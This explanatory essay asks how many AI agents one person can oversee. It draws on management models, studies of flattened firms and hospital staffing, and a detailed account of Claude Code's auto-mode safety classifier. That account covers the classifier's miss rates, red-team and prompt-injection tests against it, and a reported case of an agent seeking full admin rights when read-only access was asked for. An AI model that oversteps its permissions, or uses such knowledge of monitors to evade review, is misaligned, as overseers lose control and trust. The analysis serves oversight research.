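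### The part of each agent that takes a person's time

Spans that wide are possible only if AI can keep reducing the time that each agent takes. Alex Farach of Microsoft asks what happens if it can't, in the September 2026 version of *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*. The paper is about human managers with human workers. Each worker takes up a share c of the manager's time:

c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

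Here c₀ is the share before the firm has any AI, K is the amount of AI the firm uses for coordination, and γ is how effectively that AI saves time. AI can remove only the part of c₀ above f, the attention floor. The manager's span is 1/c, so it widens as K grows but never exceeds 1/f. If the floor is zero, the span can grow without limit.

As a made-up example, suppose each worker takes a tenth of the manager's day before AI (c₀ = 0.1) and the floor is a fiftieth of a day (f = 0.02).

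| γK | Time per worker in an eight-hour day | Span | Span if there were no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 minutes | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 29 minutes | 17 | 20 |
| 3 | 19 minutes | 25 | 40 |
| 9 | 13 minutes | 36 | 100 |
| 99 | 10 minutes | 48 | 1,000 |

The span never passes 50, however much AI the firm adds. But the floor makes little difference at first. When γK is 1, the manager can supervise 17 people with the floor and 20 without it, a difference that a real company would struggle to detect. Rapid early progress is therefore poor evidence that spans will keep widening.

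By the same numbers, a company with 1,000 agents and a span of ten needs 100 supervisors and ten managers below the executive. At a span of 36, it needs only a single layer of 28 supervisors. The company could then safely remove the managers but not the supervisors, because even at the limit of 50 agents each, it would need 20 of them.

For one person to supervise all 1,000 agents directly, the floor can be at most 0.001 of that person's time per agent, or about 29 seconds in an eight-hour day. An executive with only five hours a day has at most 18 seconds per agent, enough for either one 18-second review a day or one three-minute review every ten days.

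Farach also lets managers differ in skill, so the better ones may gain more from the same AI. If all managers have the same floor, the better ones widen their spans sooner, but all reach the same limit. An exceptional executive can exceed that limit only with a lower floor, perhaps because they make hard decisions faster.

### What the floor might consist of

In Farach's account, the floor consists of important choices between options that nobody can easily try out before committing to one. The paper gives the example of a newsroom, where AI can draft routine items but an editor still has to decide whether to run a contested story.

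The time might go on irreversible choices whose results nobody can know in advance, or on judgment, which some managers have more of than others. It might also go on accountability, if someone has to understand a decision well enough to answer for it. The model doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but they would affect the executive with 1,000 agents differently. Better AI could take over much of the judgment, but if the law required a named person to approve each large payment, approvals would still take up that person's time however good the agents became.

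Many decisions that seem to need judgment don't belong in the floor, because a company can try several options. The refund shop could test a new returns policy on 200 customers and end it if complaints rose, though it couldn't test leaving its main supplier in the same way.

Farach cites a benchmark of such decisions in software and research projects. AI models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21.0% of the time when it emerged only after much more work. This suggests that hard choices could keep needing a person for a while. But training and advice from earlier attempts improved the results, and the benchmark didn't report how well people did before they knew the outcomes. Farach says that the benchmark neither measures the floor nor shows that one is permanent.

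The paper's other evidence doesn't measure the floor either. Its main simulations use c₀ = 0.3 and various floors, including 0.06 and 0.12, which limit spans to about 17 and eight. The lowest floor, 0.005, gives a limit of 200. Farach chose these values to illustrate the model, so they aren't evidence against one person overseeing 1,000 agents.

### Whether a thousand agents need a thousand decisions

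The floor limits how far AI can widen the span only if it applies to each agent separately. If a manager spends a quarter of the day on board meetings and other duties that don't depend on the number of subordinates, the span is a quarter smaller, but AI can still widen it.

Each human worker probably needs some attention, because people have their own projects and misunderstandings. But a thousand refund agents can share one set of instructions, so if the executive decides that customers with cracked kettles no longer need to send a photo, the change applies to every agent at once. The executive's work then grows with the number of different decisions, and 10,000 agents might need hardly more attention than 1,000. If most of a company's agents work this way, it is fairly plausible that one person could oversee them all.

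It is much less plausible if each agent negotiates with a different supplier. A thousand agents then make a thousand commitments that the company can't easily undo, and each contract needs its own decision. A real company probably has agents of both kinds.

Farach thinks routine monitoring of agents may scale up while important decisions still take a person's attention, but says a separate test is needed before assuming that agents take up a manager's time per worker as people do. For human teams, Farach proposes checking whether managers still spend time on important decisions for each subordinate as AI takes over the routine work. A company could run a similar test when it goes from 50 agents to 100 doing the same kind of work. If the total time people need for important decisions doubles while their error rate stays the same, each agent requires some minimum amount of human time. If the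 total barely changes, one person may be able to oversee many more agents.

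## The case that software can do the filtering and escalating

Even if every agent needs some minimum amount of attention, software could provide it instead of the executive or any other person. It could take over the managers' job of checking the agents' routine work, settle most of the agents' questions and escalate the few that need a human.

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor who founded the Chinese company 01.AI, agrees that agents need managing. In his Financial Times column *AI agents need middle managers too* (2026), he argues that the roles companies built to move and reconcile information must change once that work becomes very cheap. In a People's Daily article two months earlier, *靠什么赢在AI时代* (2026), Lee gave the job of managing agents to people. He wants companies to appoint "directly responsible individuals", who each own a business target, direct a batch of AI workers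 and take full responsibility for the results. In a start-up, they might make up 70% to 80% of the core team. A large, older company, he says, should begin by giving the role to its best middle managers, because drastic change could cause chaos. The chief executive gets a "manager AI" that works through options and makes recommendations, but a person still makes the final decision.

These people would stand between the executive and the agents, so they would be a layer, whatever their title. If each directed fifty agents, the company with 1,000 agents would need twenty of them, more than the seven managers it started with. Lee also has a commercial interest in companies rebuilding themselves around AI, since 01.AI has shifted its business towards helping traditional companies do so, according to Xinhua's interview *新华访谈丨对话李开复* (2026). *To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers*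 (Srinivasan and Wei, 2026) proposes a similar human job and compares it to the product manager, a role that emerged with the software industry.

Software could still do much of the work these people would otherwise do, and filtering is probably the easiest part to hand over. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning isn't feasible because the knowledge it needs is scattered among many people. They argue that powerful AI changes who should make decisions, partly by writing down local knowledge once held only in people's heads and partly by letting decision-makers take in far more information. At the refund shop, perhaps only the four managers know that one courier crushes boxes in wet weather. If the pattern is in the agents' records, software can find it and put it in the weekly summary.

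Checking is harder to hand over to software. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) ask how many agents a human expert can reliably oversee without getting too tired or making too many errors. They expect the number to depend on the goal, the field, the reliability of everyone involved and how much the company will pay for accuracy. In their framework, the overseer can be a person or an AI agent. Software can easily check some work, such as a mathematical proof, but open-ended research needs either a very trustworthy agent or a lot of human labour. They also want stricter controls on irreversible actions, so an agent that sends emails needs closer watching than one that drafts them. The framework is a proposal, and the evidence on how well software does this checking comes from other sources.

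### How an automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer checks each action that an agent proposes before it happens. It estimates the risk, then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. The refund shop could have one that scores every payment from 0 to 100, allows those below 20, blocks those above 80 and sends the rest to the head of operations. If 3% of the day's 10,000 requests score between 20 and 80, the head of operations gets 300 cases. Raising the lower limit to 30 might halve that number, but the other 150 payments would then go out without human review.

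The best-documented reviewer of this kind is part of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code on a user's computer. Claude Code used to ask the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In "auto mode", software answers most of those requests instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced this default for individual and team subscribers in August, and an October update extended it to most of Anthropic's Claude apps.

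Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how software can filter an AI agent's actions. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. Edits inside the project's folder also go ahead without review, because programmers keep earlier versions of their files and can restore them. Most other actions, such as running a command or contacting a website, go to a classifier, an AI model that sorts them into safe and dangerous.

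The classifier starts with a quick yes-or-no check, made without reasoning and under instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the classifier does a slow check, reasoning before it decides. Most actions pass the quick check, so the slow one seldom runs. It compares the action with more than twenty kinds that it should block, such as destroying data or sending it outside the company, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.

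During both checks, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. In tests, the classifier did worse when it was also given the agent's messages and the results of its actions.

When the classifier blocks something, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way to do the job. In one case at Anthropic, the classifier blocked Claude when somebody asked for read-only access to billing records and Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there's no user to ask, the session ends.

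Agents can also delegate to other agents, and the reviewer checks these handoffs, as a layer of managers ought to. Tomašev and colleagues worry about long chains of delegation in which each agent carries out any instruction that doesn't break a clear rule, so a small misunderstanding at the top gets passed all the way down. Auto mode checks the instruction when one agent hands work to another, because the receiving agent would otherwise treat it as the user's own request. It checks again when the results come back.

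These checks determine whether an agent may do something, but they don't tell it what to do when it lacks the knowledge to finish. If 200 of the 1,000 daily exceptions in the company with 1,000 agents are requests for permission, a reviewer like this one might handle most of them, but the other 800 need an answer from someone or something that knows more.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on three sets of actions and measured the quick check separately from the whole process.

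| | Quick check only | Quick and slow checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks allowed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slow check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose that each of the 20,000 daily tasks in the company with 1,000 agents includes one action for the classifier to check, and that 100 of those actions are dangerous. The quick check alone would miss about seven of them and block about 1,700 harmless actions. Both checks together would miss 17 and block about 80 harmless actions. If each false alarm took the executive three minutes, adding the slow check would cut that work from 85 hours a day to four, but it would also let through ten more dangerous actions a day, and whether that is acceptable depends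 on what those actions are.

The 52 dangerous cases came from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic tried to fix this with better instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

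Later versions of the classifier seem to be better. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks building attacks against it, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the classifier also caught more of the attacks Anthropic had never seen. Apollo designed these attacks to be difficult, so 7% isn't an estimate of how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

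### How people compare

The classifier's 17% miss rate looks less bad when compared with the performance of the people it replaces. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of the prompts were harmless. To find out whether users were paying attention, Anthropic needed prompts it knew were dangerous.

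It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do programming tasks in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). The testers also got worse as a session went on, which fits approval fatigue, the decline in care as a reviewer approves one request after another.

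The testers would also have added very little as a backup. Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and the testers had stopped only six of those, so the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%. A person who saw only the few cases the software was unsure about might do much better, but the study didn't test that arrangement.

The result is strong evidence against asking a person to approve every step, but weaker evidence against middle managers, because the two jobs differ. A tester sees a long run of mostly harmless prompts and has no stake in the project, while a refund manager sees cases that an agent has already failed to settle and hears about it when a decision goes wrong. Even the early article on auto mode described the switch as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews each action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

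The company also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode did harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting records from a live database. But users chose their own mode, so those in auto mode may have been doing safer work. And because the sample leaves out unflagged sessions, the figures don't measure how often either mode leads to harm overall.

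Another test provides little evidence of what the reviewer adds. The outside firm Trajectory Labs tried to hijack Claude Code by planting hostile instructions in material it would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded even with permission checks switched off, so there were almost no successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent.

Anthropic makes the product, commissioned or ran all these tests and chose which results to publish. It also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, and it reports that business customers who adopt auto mode finish about 25% more code changes. Publishing the 17% miss rate counts in its favour, but someone outside Anthropic should repeat the comparison with the testers, preferably with people working on their own projects.

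### A safe action in a bad project

A reviewer that checks one action at a time can't assess whether the project is worth doing. It might correctly allow 5,000 commands in a row while an agent builds a feature nobody wants. It would also allow the refund agents' 300 wrong refusals a day, since refusing a claim is an ordinary action they are permitted to take.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual actions. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, and a rejected plan isn't necessarily a bad one. But a user who rejects a plan is usually telling the agent what they want, which it couldn't have known. Asking people about plans and leaving individual commands to software therefore seems sensible.

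At companies that use auto mode, software has largely replaced human approval of each step, but people still judge the outcome. At Adobe, agents build and check pricing pages for more than ninety countries, and engineers review the finished code changes. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents run research overnight and people review the results in the morning.

That helps only if there are enough people to judge the outcomes. If 1,000 agents each finish one piece of work overnight and a proper review takes ten minutes, the reviews add up to 167 hours. The executive no longer has to approve individual commands, but now has a review queue longer than the 50 hours of exceptions.

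Another AI system could also review the finished work. That should go fairly well when there is a clear test of success, as with code that must produce known results. When there isn't, reviewing the work requires understanding the company's goals, and the reviewer may share the agents' blind spots, as the AI manager in Anthropic's office shop did.

### Noticing, judging and stopping

Oversight consists of noticing that something may be wrong, judging whether it is and what to do about it, and stopping it if necessary. Suppose the refund shop's daily refusals rise from 1,700 to 2,000 after the policy change. A person or a program has to notice the rise. Then someone has to work out whether the agents have misread the policy or customers are returning more things late. If the agents have misread it, they have to stop refusing refunds until they have new instructions.

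Software is well suited to noticing problems that leave a pattern in the records. It can check all 10,000 decisions every day without becoming less thorough, while a manager might read fifty. But it will miss patterns nobody has thought to look for, and it can raise so many alarms that people stop reading them.

Removing a layer of managers needn't make it slower to stop agents, because one person can give a halt order to 1,000 agents about as easily as to one. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of such an order. At their usual pace, the refund shop's agents would decide about four more requests in that time.

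But somebody has to decide to give the order, and a mistaken halt is harmful. If the head of operations stops the refund agents, everyone with a valid claim has to wait too, so a careful executive will want to investigate first. If that takes a day, the shop will have wrongly refused another 300 customers, and it hardly matters whether the halt itself takes 35 seconds or ten minutes.

Software has made the least progress so far on judging, although companies are working on it. Some of Anthropic's monitors use interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, to translate a model's internal activity into text. In principle, that could reveal what an agent is trying to do as well as what it does. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools in production, but that the tools aren't yet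 reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, a person still has to investigate what these monitors flag.

### Someone has to set the limits

An automated reviewer enforces limits that people choose. Auto mode comes with default rules, but a company can change which systems count as trusted, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. When the company adds a server to the trusted list, it makes the kind of decision managers used to make case by case, but the decision now applies to every agent at once.

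People don't always set an agent's permissions carefully. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Claude Code's auto mode ignores the broadest of those rules. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to turn the checks off altogether. A company short of reviewers would face similar pressure to loosen its limits.

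Setting and auditing limits probably takes far less time than reviewing every case, but the audit has to be designed carefully. If the software allows 17 dangerous actions a day among nearly 20,000 harmless ones, an auditor who reads 100 allowed actions at random has only about an 8% chance of finding even one. Planting 100 dangerous actions in a safe test environment works much better. The software would let about 17 through, and the auditor would know the miss rate to within seven or eight percentage points. One person could run that test every week. But it covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, so the company would still need people who know the work well enough to think of new ones. This may be harder than Cloudflare expects, because it counted internal auditors among the "measurers" it cut.

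The executive who sets the limits may also be the one who needs limiting. The business school IMD warns that automating middle managers removes an ethical check, and criticises the view that managers merely carry out leaders' decisions. A refund manager can object to an order to refuse every claim over $100, or at least delay carrying it out. Auto mode compares an agent's actions with what the user asked for, so it offers little protection when the request itself is the problem. Companies can add rules that no user may override, and Anthropic already has one against sending a company's secrets elsewhere. Such rules constrain employees well enough, but they constrain the executive only if someone else controls them.

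### Someone still has to answer for the result

Software can't be fined, dismissed or sued, so a person or a company remains answerable for what the software approves. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, spot unexpected behaviour, avoid relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

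An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The duties would cover agents that reject job applicants, but almost certainly not agents that refund kettles.

Supporters of automated review can reply that the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision. One trained person could oversee the reviewing software, read its reports, test it with planted cases and keep the power to stop it. For a system that makes thousands of similar decisions, that may well be better oversight than having someone click "approve" on each one.

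The executive could try to satisfy the law by taking the oversight role for all 1,000 agents, but would still have limited time to check them. Lee's directly responsible individuals have the same problem on a smaller scale, because being fully responsible for a batch of agents doesn't give them more hours to check it. The Act requires effective oversight but sets no general limit on how many agents one person may oversee. Since the duties haven't started, no court has yet had to decide when one person has too many.

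## What happened when companies removed layers

Companies were removing layers of managers long before they had AI agents, and a few researchers have tracked who took over the managers' decisions. Most of this evidence concerns the top of large American firms. *The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2003) begins with the example of General Electric. When the chairman of its finance arm, GE Capital, resigned in 2002, the heads of its four businesses began reporting directly to GE's chief executive, Jeffrey Immelt. Immelt said he wanted "more contact with the financial services teams" and faster decisions.

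### Who reports to the chief executive

Rajan and Wulf found the same pattern at more than 300 large US firms between 1986 and 1998. They used a confidential pay survey that recorded each senior manager's boss and how many levels separated the manager from the board. The number of positions between the chief executive and the division heads, the lowest-level managers responsible for a business's profits, fell by more than a quarter. In her 2012 article *The Flattened Firm*, Wulf says the average fell from about 1.6 positions to 1.2, equivalent to four in ten division heads each losing one boss above them.

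Chief executives also took on more direct reports. The average number rose from 4.4 to 8.2 according to the 2003 paper, and from 4.5 to almost seven according to Wulf's later article.

A company can produce figures like these without removing anybody, by merging small divisions into bigger ones whose heads may be important enough to report to the chief executive. To rule this out, Rajan and Wulf followed the same division posts over several years. The divisions stayed about the same size, but their heads still moved closer to the top. Some firms had clearly removed a post in between, as the number of firms with a chief operating officer fell by about 20%.

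In *Who Lives in the C-Suite?* (2014), Guadalupe, Li and Wulf found that the average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive grew from 4.7 to 9.8. About four of the five added posts went to functional managers rather than division heads. A functional manager runs one kind of work, such as finance or personnel, for the whole company.

Specialists like these can take work off the chief executive. Suppose the refund shop removes its four refund managers and sends their 200 daily exceptions to the head of operations, but also gives the head of operations a payments specialist and a fraud specialist. If the specialists settle 150 of the exceptions, the head of operations has 50 left. The org chart has one fewer layer, but people other than the head of operations still settle three-quarters of the exceptions.

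These firms therefore aren't examples of one person taking on a whole layer's work. The division heads were also senior managers with large staffs, so the chief executive didn't inherit thousands of small decisions when a firm removed a layer above them. The pay survey covered senior posts and only a sample of lower ones, so it can't show what happened to supervisors like the refund managers.

### Whether control moved up or down

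Flattening is supposed to push decisions down to the people closest to the work, and Rajan and Wulf thought this was partly happening. Firms made more of their division heads company officers, which gave them more authority. Division heads who moved closer to the top also earned more, with larger long-term incentives, even after accounting for the number of people they managed. Rajan and Wulf concluded that chief executives were relying on incentives instead of close monitoring and weren't trying to do the missing managers' work themselves.

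By 2012, Wulf had shifted her emphasis, arguing that flattening had often given those at the top more control. Her evidence was pay patterns, interviews with seven chief executives and records of how 65 chief executives spent their time. The pay evidence is the hardest to interpret, because she and Rajan had earlier taken higher pay for division heads as a sign of delegation.

The interviews are more direct evidence. The chief executives told Wulf they had flattened their firms to get closer to the businesses and get unfiltered information, much as Immelt had said at GE. Seven people is a very small sample, and executives don't always know or admit why they reorganised. But an executive who wanted to leave decisions to the divisions would have had less reason to seek more contact with them.

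In the time records, chief executives with wider spans had more meetings but didn't work longer hours, so that contact may have taken time from other things. Suppose an executive works fifty hours a week and spends two of them with each direct report. Going from five direct reports to ten would mean giving up ten hours of something else. That might be useless travel, or it might be time spent reading documents closely enough to notice that something is wrong. The records don't show whether the executives' judgment got worse as a result.

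People who sell or study AI tools expect this burden to disappear. Andy Williamson, who runs the training company ONLC, told Goldman that a mid-level manager can spend about a third of the week in meetings, mostly to keep people in sync, and that software can now handle that coordination. Bret Greenstein of the consultancy West Monroe told her that chief executives now learn things as fast as anyone on the team, so "you don't really need a translator." He may well be right about information, but Wulf's chief executives wanted it so that they could get more involved, and better information could fill their days with more decisions.

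Wulf's two accounts could each be right about different decisions. A chief executive might decide which businesses to invest in while leaving prices and hiring to the division heads. Rajan and Wulf found it hard to call the change either centralisation or decentralisation.

### Tools that reduce the need for a manager

Technology also changed during those decades, and Bloom and colleagues found that information tools and communication networks had different effects on who made decisions. The more recent *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* (Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam, 2026) makes a distinction that is more useful for AI agents, between tools that let a manager supervise more and tools that reduce how much supervision subordinates need.

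Tools that help managers process cases and tools that help workers coordinate can both reduce the number of managers, but they have different effects on who decides. If software summarises each refund dispute, the manager gets through more disputes and still decides them all. If the clerks can see each other's cases on a shared board and sort out overlaps, fewer disputes reach the manager.

Gulati and colleagues tested this on collaboration software such as Jira and Smartsheet, which they expected to work mainly by reducing the need for supervision. They followed 3,017 US public firms from 2010 to 2019 and compared those that adopted such software with those that hadn't. After adoption, the number of managers relative to employees fell by 3.2%. That is about six fewer managers at a firm that started with 200, if its workforce stayed the same size. The firms' job advertisements for non-managers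 also used 5% to 7% more language about working without close direction.

The wording of job advertisements is an indirect measure of who makes decisions, because an employer can ask for self-starters and then require approval for everything they do. The study also measured how many managers firms kept, but not whether that was enough. A firm that wrongly believed its staff needed less supervision would also cut managers, and the mistakes those managers would have caught wouldn't appear in the data.

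Gulati and colleagues count managers instead of layers because firms with different numbers of layers can have the same amount of managers' time available. They illustrate this with two ten-person firms that each have five managers, one with more layers and the other with wider spans. Likewise, if the hypothetical company with 1,000 agents moved all seven of its managers from two layers into one, it would be flatter but would still have just as many hours for reviewing exceptions.

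### Performance at firms with more layers

*Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) has the broadest evidence on how layers relate to results. Few large companies publish their org charts, so Ewens and Giroud inferred the layers at 3,454 US public firms from the online résumés of 18.1 million employees. If people often move from analyst to team leader but rarely the other way, the team leader's job probably ranks higher. If they move in both directions between two jobs, the jobs probably belong to the same layer. By this method, the average firm has six layers.

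Ewens and Giroud found that firms with more layers had better operating performance, steadier share prices and less volatile underlying businesses. They caution in an October 2025 draft that these findings are correlations. The lower business volatility is consistent with managers dealing with problems before they became serious, but a stable, profitable firm can also afford to keep more managers, and a firm in an unpredictable business may avoid having many layers.

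Flatter firms did better when COVID-19 struck, which Ewens and Giroud interpret as a sign that they adapt faster. Layers may therefore help a firm avoid routine mistakes but slow its response when conditions change suddenly. An executive directly above 1,000 agents could change all their instructions in an afternoon, which would be useful in a crisis like the start of the pandemic.

The study also found that firms flattened after adopting AI. In the October draft, which used a smaller sample, this result was significant only at the 10% level, meaning a pattern at least as strong would appear about one time in ten if AI adoption had no effect. That draft measured adoption by how much firms advertised for AI skills, and its résumé data ran from 2016 to 2023, before agents did much of anyone's work. It also put the average firm at ten layers instead of six, so these estimates depend a good deal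 on the data and method.

*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* reports a similar finding by Babina and colleagues, that firms investing in AI shifted towards flatter structures, with proportionally fewer mid-level and senior employees. Neither finding shows how well the remaining managers supervised others.

Surveys can't fill that gap. The widely repeated figure that 41% of employees saw their company trim management layers comes from the recruitment and consulting firm Korn Ferry, which asked 15,000 professionals around the world. They reported what they had noticed, and Korn Ferry has an interest in the subject because it advises companies on how to organise their staff. The figure is also a share of employees, not companies. If one company with 4,100 employees removed a layer and nine companies with 5,900 employees between them didn't, 41% of the employees would correctly report a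 cut, though only one company in ten had made one.

### Errors and accidents when supervisors have more to cover

Hospitals offer better evidence on oversight because they record deaths, falls and infections. The largest study concerns anaesthesia. In many US hospitals, one anaesthesiologist covers several overlapping operations while a nurse anaesthetist or trainee stays with each patient. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022) covers major surgery at 23 hospitals from 2010 to 2017. The researchers used sign-in and sign-out times to calculate the average number of operations the anaesthesiologist was covering during each patient's surgery. They matched patients with similar health, operations and hospitals, and counted those who died within thirty days or had a major complication.

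| Operations covered at once | Patients | Died or had a major complication |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

The risk of death or a major complication rose by 0.19 percentage points from the first row to the second and by another 0.50 points from the second to the third, which is about seven more patients in every thousand overall. The researchers didn't assign anaesthesiologists to operations at random, so a hidden difference between the patients could explain part of the increase, although the matching was careful and the sample was very large.

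One hospital would find it hard to spot an increase of this size. If it did 3,000 of these operations a year, it would have about 173 bad outcomes instead of 152, a difference it could easily attribute to chance. The savings would be obvious to everyone, because the hospital would need only half as many anaesthesiologists if each covered four operations instead of two.

Less supervision doesn't always go with worse results. *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* compares 8,309 operations that trainee surgeons did under supervision with 3,056 that they did alone. The risk of death was nearly identical, although the statistical uncertainty allows for a risk up to 12% lower or 16% higher without supervision. Senior surgeons presumably let trainees operate alone when the trainee was ready and the case looked manageable. If so, the result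 supports leaving work unsupervised after somebody competent has decided that it's safe, which is different from leaving it unsupervised because the supervisor has gone.

Studies of nurse managers are closer to ordinary management. AONL's *Manageable nurse manager workloads may yield better outcomes* summarises a study by Nora Warshawsky and colleagues of 255 nurse managers, who oversaw 296 units in 47 hospitals. Units whose managers were responsible for more nurses and beds had higher rates of patient falls and nurse turnover. The study compared units at one point in time, so it can't show that adding nurses to a manager's team caused any falls.

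Wider research is limited. A review, *Nurse Manager Span of Control in Hospital Settings* (2023), found 21 articles, only three of which covered effects on patients. Wider spans were associated with more medication errors and more hospital-acquired infections. The reviewers rated three of the 21 articles as quasi-experimental, meaning they compared groups without fully random assignment, and none as randomised trials. Results for staff were mixed, with one study linking wider spans to greater flexibility and professional development.

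The same review offers a plausible explanation for the errors. Nurse managers spend much of their time on staffing, patients and meetings, which leaves less time for important but less urgent work, such as assessing nurses' competence and managing quality. An overloaded refund manager would drop spot checks for the same reason.

There may also be a point beyond which a wider span of control does harm. *Communication Skills and Transformational Leadership Style of First-Line Nurse Managers* attributes this idea to Meier and Bohte, and cites a study by Gittell in which groups with an average span of 34 performed worse than groups with an average of nine. The point could be anywhere between those two numbers. It probably also varies with the work, since nurse managers in Spanish public hospitals have an average of 27 registered nurses each, with a range of one to 105.

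Only one of these studies looked at a company that had just cut staff. *Empowerment, span of control, and safety performance in work teams* (Hechanova-Alampay and Beehr, 2001) covered 24 workgroups with 531 employees at a large chemical company after it had reorganised. Groups whose supervisors had wider spans had more accidents and admitted to more unsafe behaviour. Trained raters also judged how empowered each group was, meaning how much say it had over its own work, and the more empowered groups had fewer accidents and admitted to less unsafe behaviour.

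Once Hechanova-Alampay and Beehr took empowerment into account, however, span no longer helped to predict safety. A wide span may do little harm if the group can run itself. Or wide spans and low empowerment may usually have occurred together, in which case 24 groups are too few to separate their effects. The researchers also had no measurements from before the cuts, so they couldn't tell whether safety had got worse.

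A field experiment gives some support to the view that spans, the number of people under each supervisor, matter. In *Collaboration workplace practice adoption and performance*, Brahm and colleagues (2026) tested a programme that got managers and workers to collaborate on safety. The programme increased safety training and made accidents rarer and less severe, without firms hiring more workers. It worked better where spans were narrower. A supervisor with fewer people plausibly has more time to establish a new practice, but the experiment did not vary spans, so firms with narrow spans may have differed in other ways.

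### Why fewer recorded errors can be bad news

All this research depends on someone recording the errors. In *Relationships between nurse managers' work activities, nurses' job satisfaction, patient satisfaction, and medication errors at the unit level*, two hospitals recorded nearly 10 and 15 times as many medication errors as a third. Patients at the third hospital may have been much safer, but its nurses may also have been less willing to report mistakes. Units where managers did more planning and evaluating also recorded more errors. Some of those managers were probably finding errors that others missed, since evaluating the work is unlikely to make nurses worse at giving out medicine.

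A company that removes managers could easily be misled in the same way. Suppose the refund managers find forty wrong decisions a month through spot checks, and customers report another ten. After the managers leave, the shop records only the ten that customers report, so recorded errors fall by 80%. The head of operations may think the agents have improved, although they are making as many mistakes as before.

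To find out what happened, the shop could take random samples of closed cases from before and after the change and have reviewers judge them without knowing which period each came from. With 1,000 cases from each period, a rise in the error rate from 3% to 6% would be clear, but a rise from 3% to 4% could be chance. The shop would also have to check whether anything else had changed. Caliendo and colleagues found that French firms that drop a layer are often shrinking, and that alone could change how many mistakes a firm makes.

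### From staff to agents

The main reason to expect similar effects with agents is that the supervisor is still a person, with no more hours in the day than Wulf's chief executives had. An executive might neglect quality checks because 200 agents' questions are waiting, just as a nurse manager might neglect them because a ward is short of staff.

But nurses and factory workers fall ill, quarrel, leave, and need training one at a time, which takes up a supervisor's time in ways that agents don't. Wide spans may do harm partly because managers neglect these things. AONL's *Study: High-performing nurse managers decrease patient falls* describes research in which good managers reduced falls by building supportive relationships among nurses. Such relationships among copies of the same AI model seem unlikely to help patients, so to the extent that wide spans do harm by weakening relationships among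 staff, the hospital studies overstate the danger of giving one person many agents.

The firms that Rajan and Wulf studied also had a substitute for close supervision that doesn't work for agents. They made division heads company officers and gave them long-term incentives, so a division head who made bad decisions could lose money and a career. An agent has no money or career to lose, so share options won't make it more careful, though its developer can train it to pursue a goal and its owner can replace it. Lee's proposal for directly responsible individuals would let a company offer these incentives to the people who direct the agents, but the company would then be keeping a human layer.

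Collaboration software reduced the need for managers partly because colleagues could coordinate with each other. Agents can share a board just as easily, and they will probably keep it more up to date. But if agents make correlated errors, an executive should be less reassured when they agree than when ten clerks do.

An anaesthesiologist can leave the operating theatre because a trained person stays with the patient and calls for help when something goes wrong. Agents often fail to call for help, as they did in Trinh and colleagues' tests. An executive who relies on them to do so is therefore in a weaker position than an anaesthesiologist overseeing the same number of operations. Alarms that don't depend on the agent, like a monitor beside the patient, would make the executive's position more like the anaesthesiologist's.

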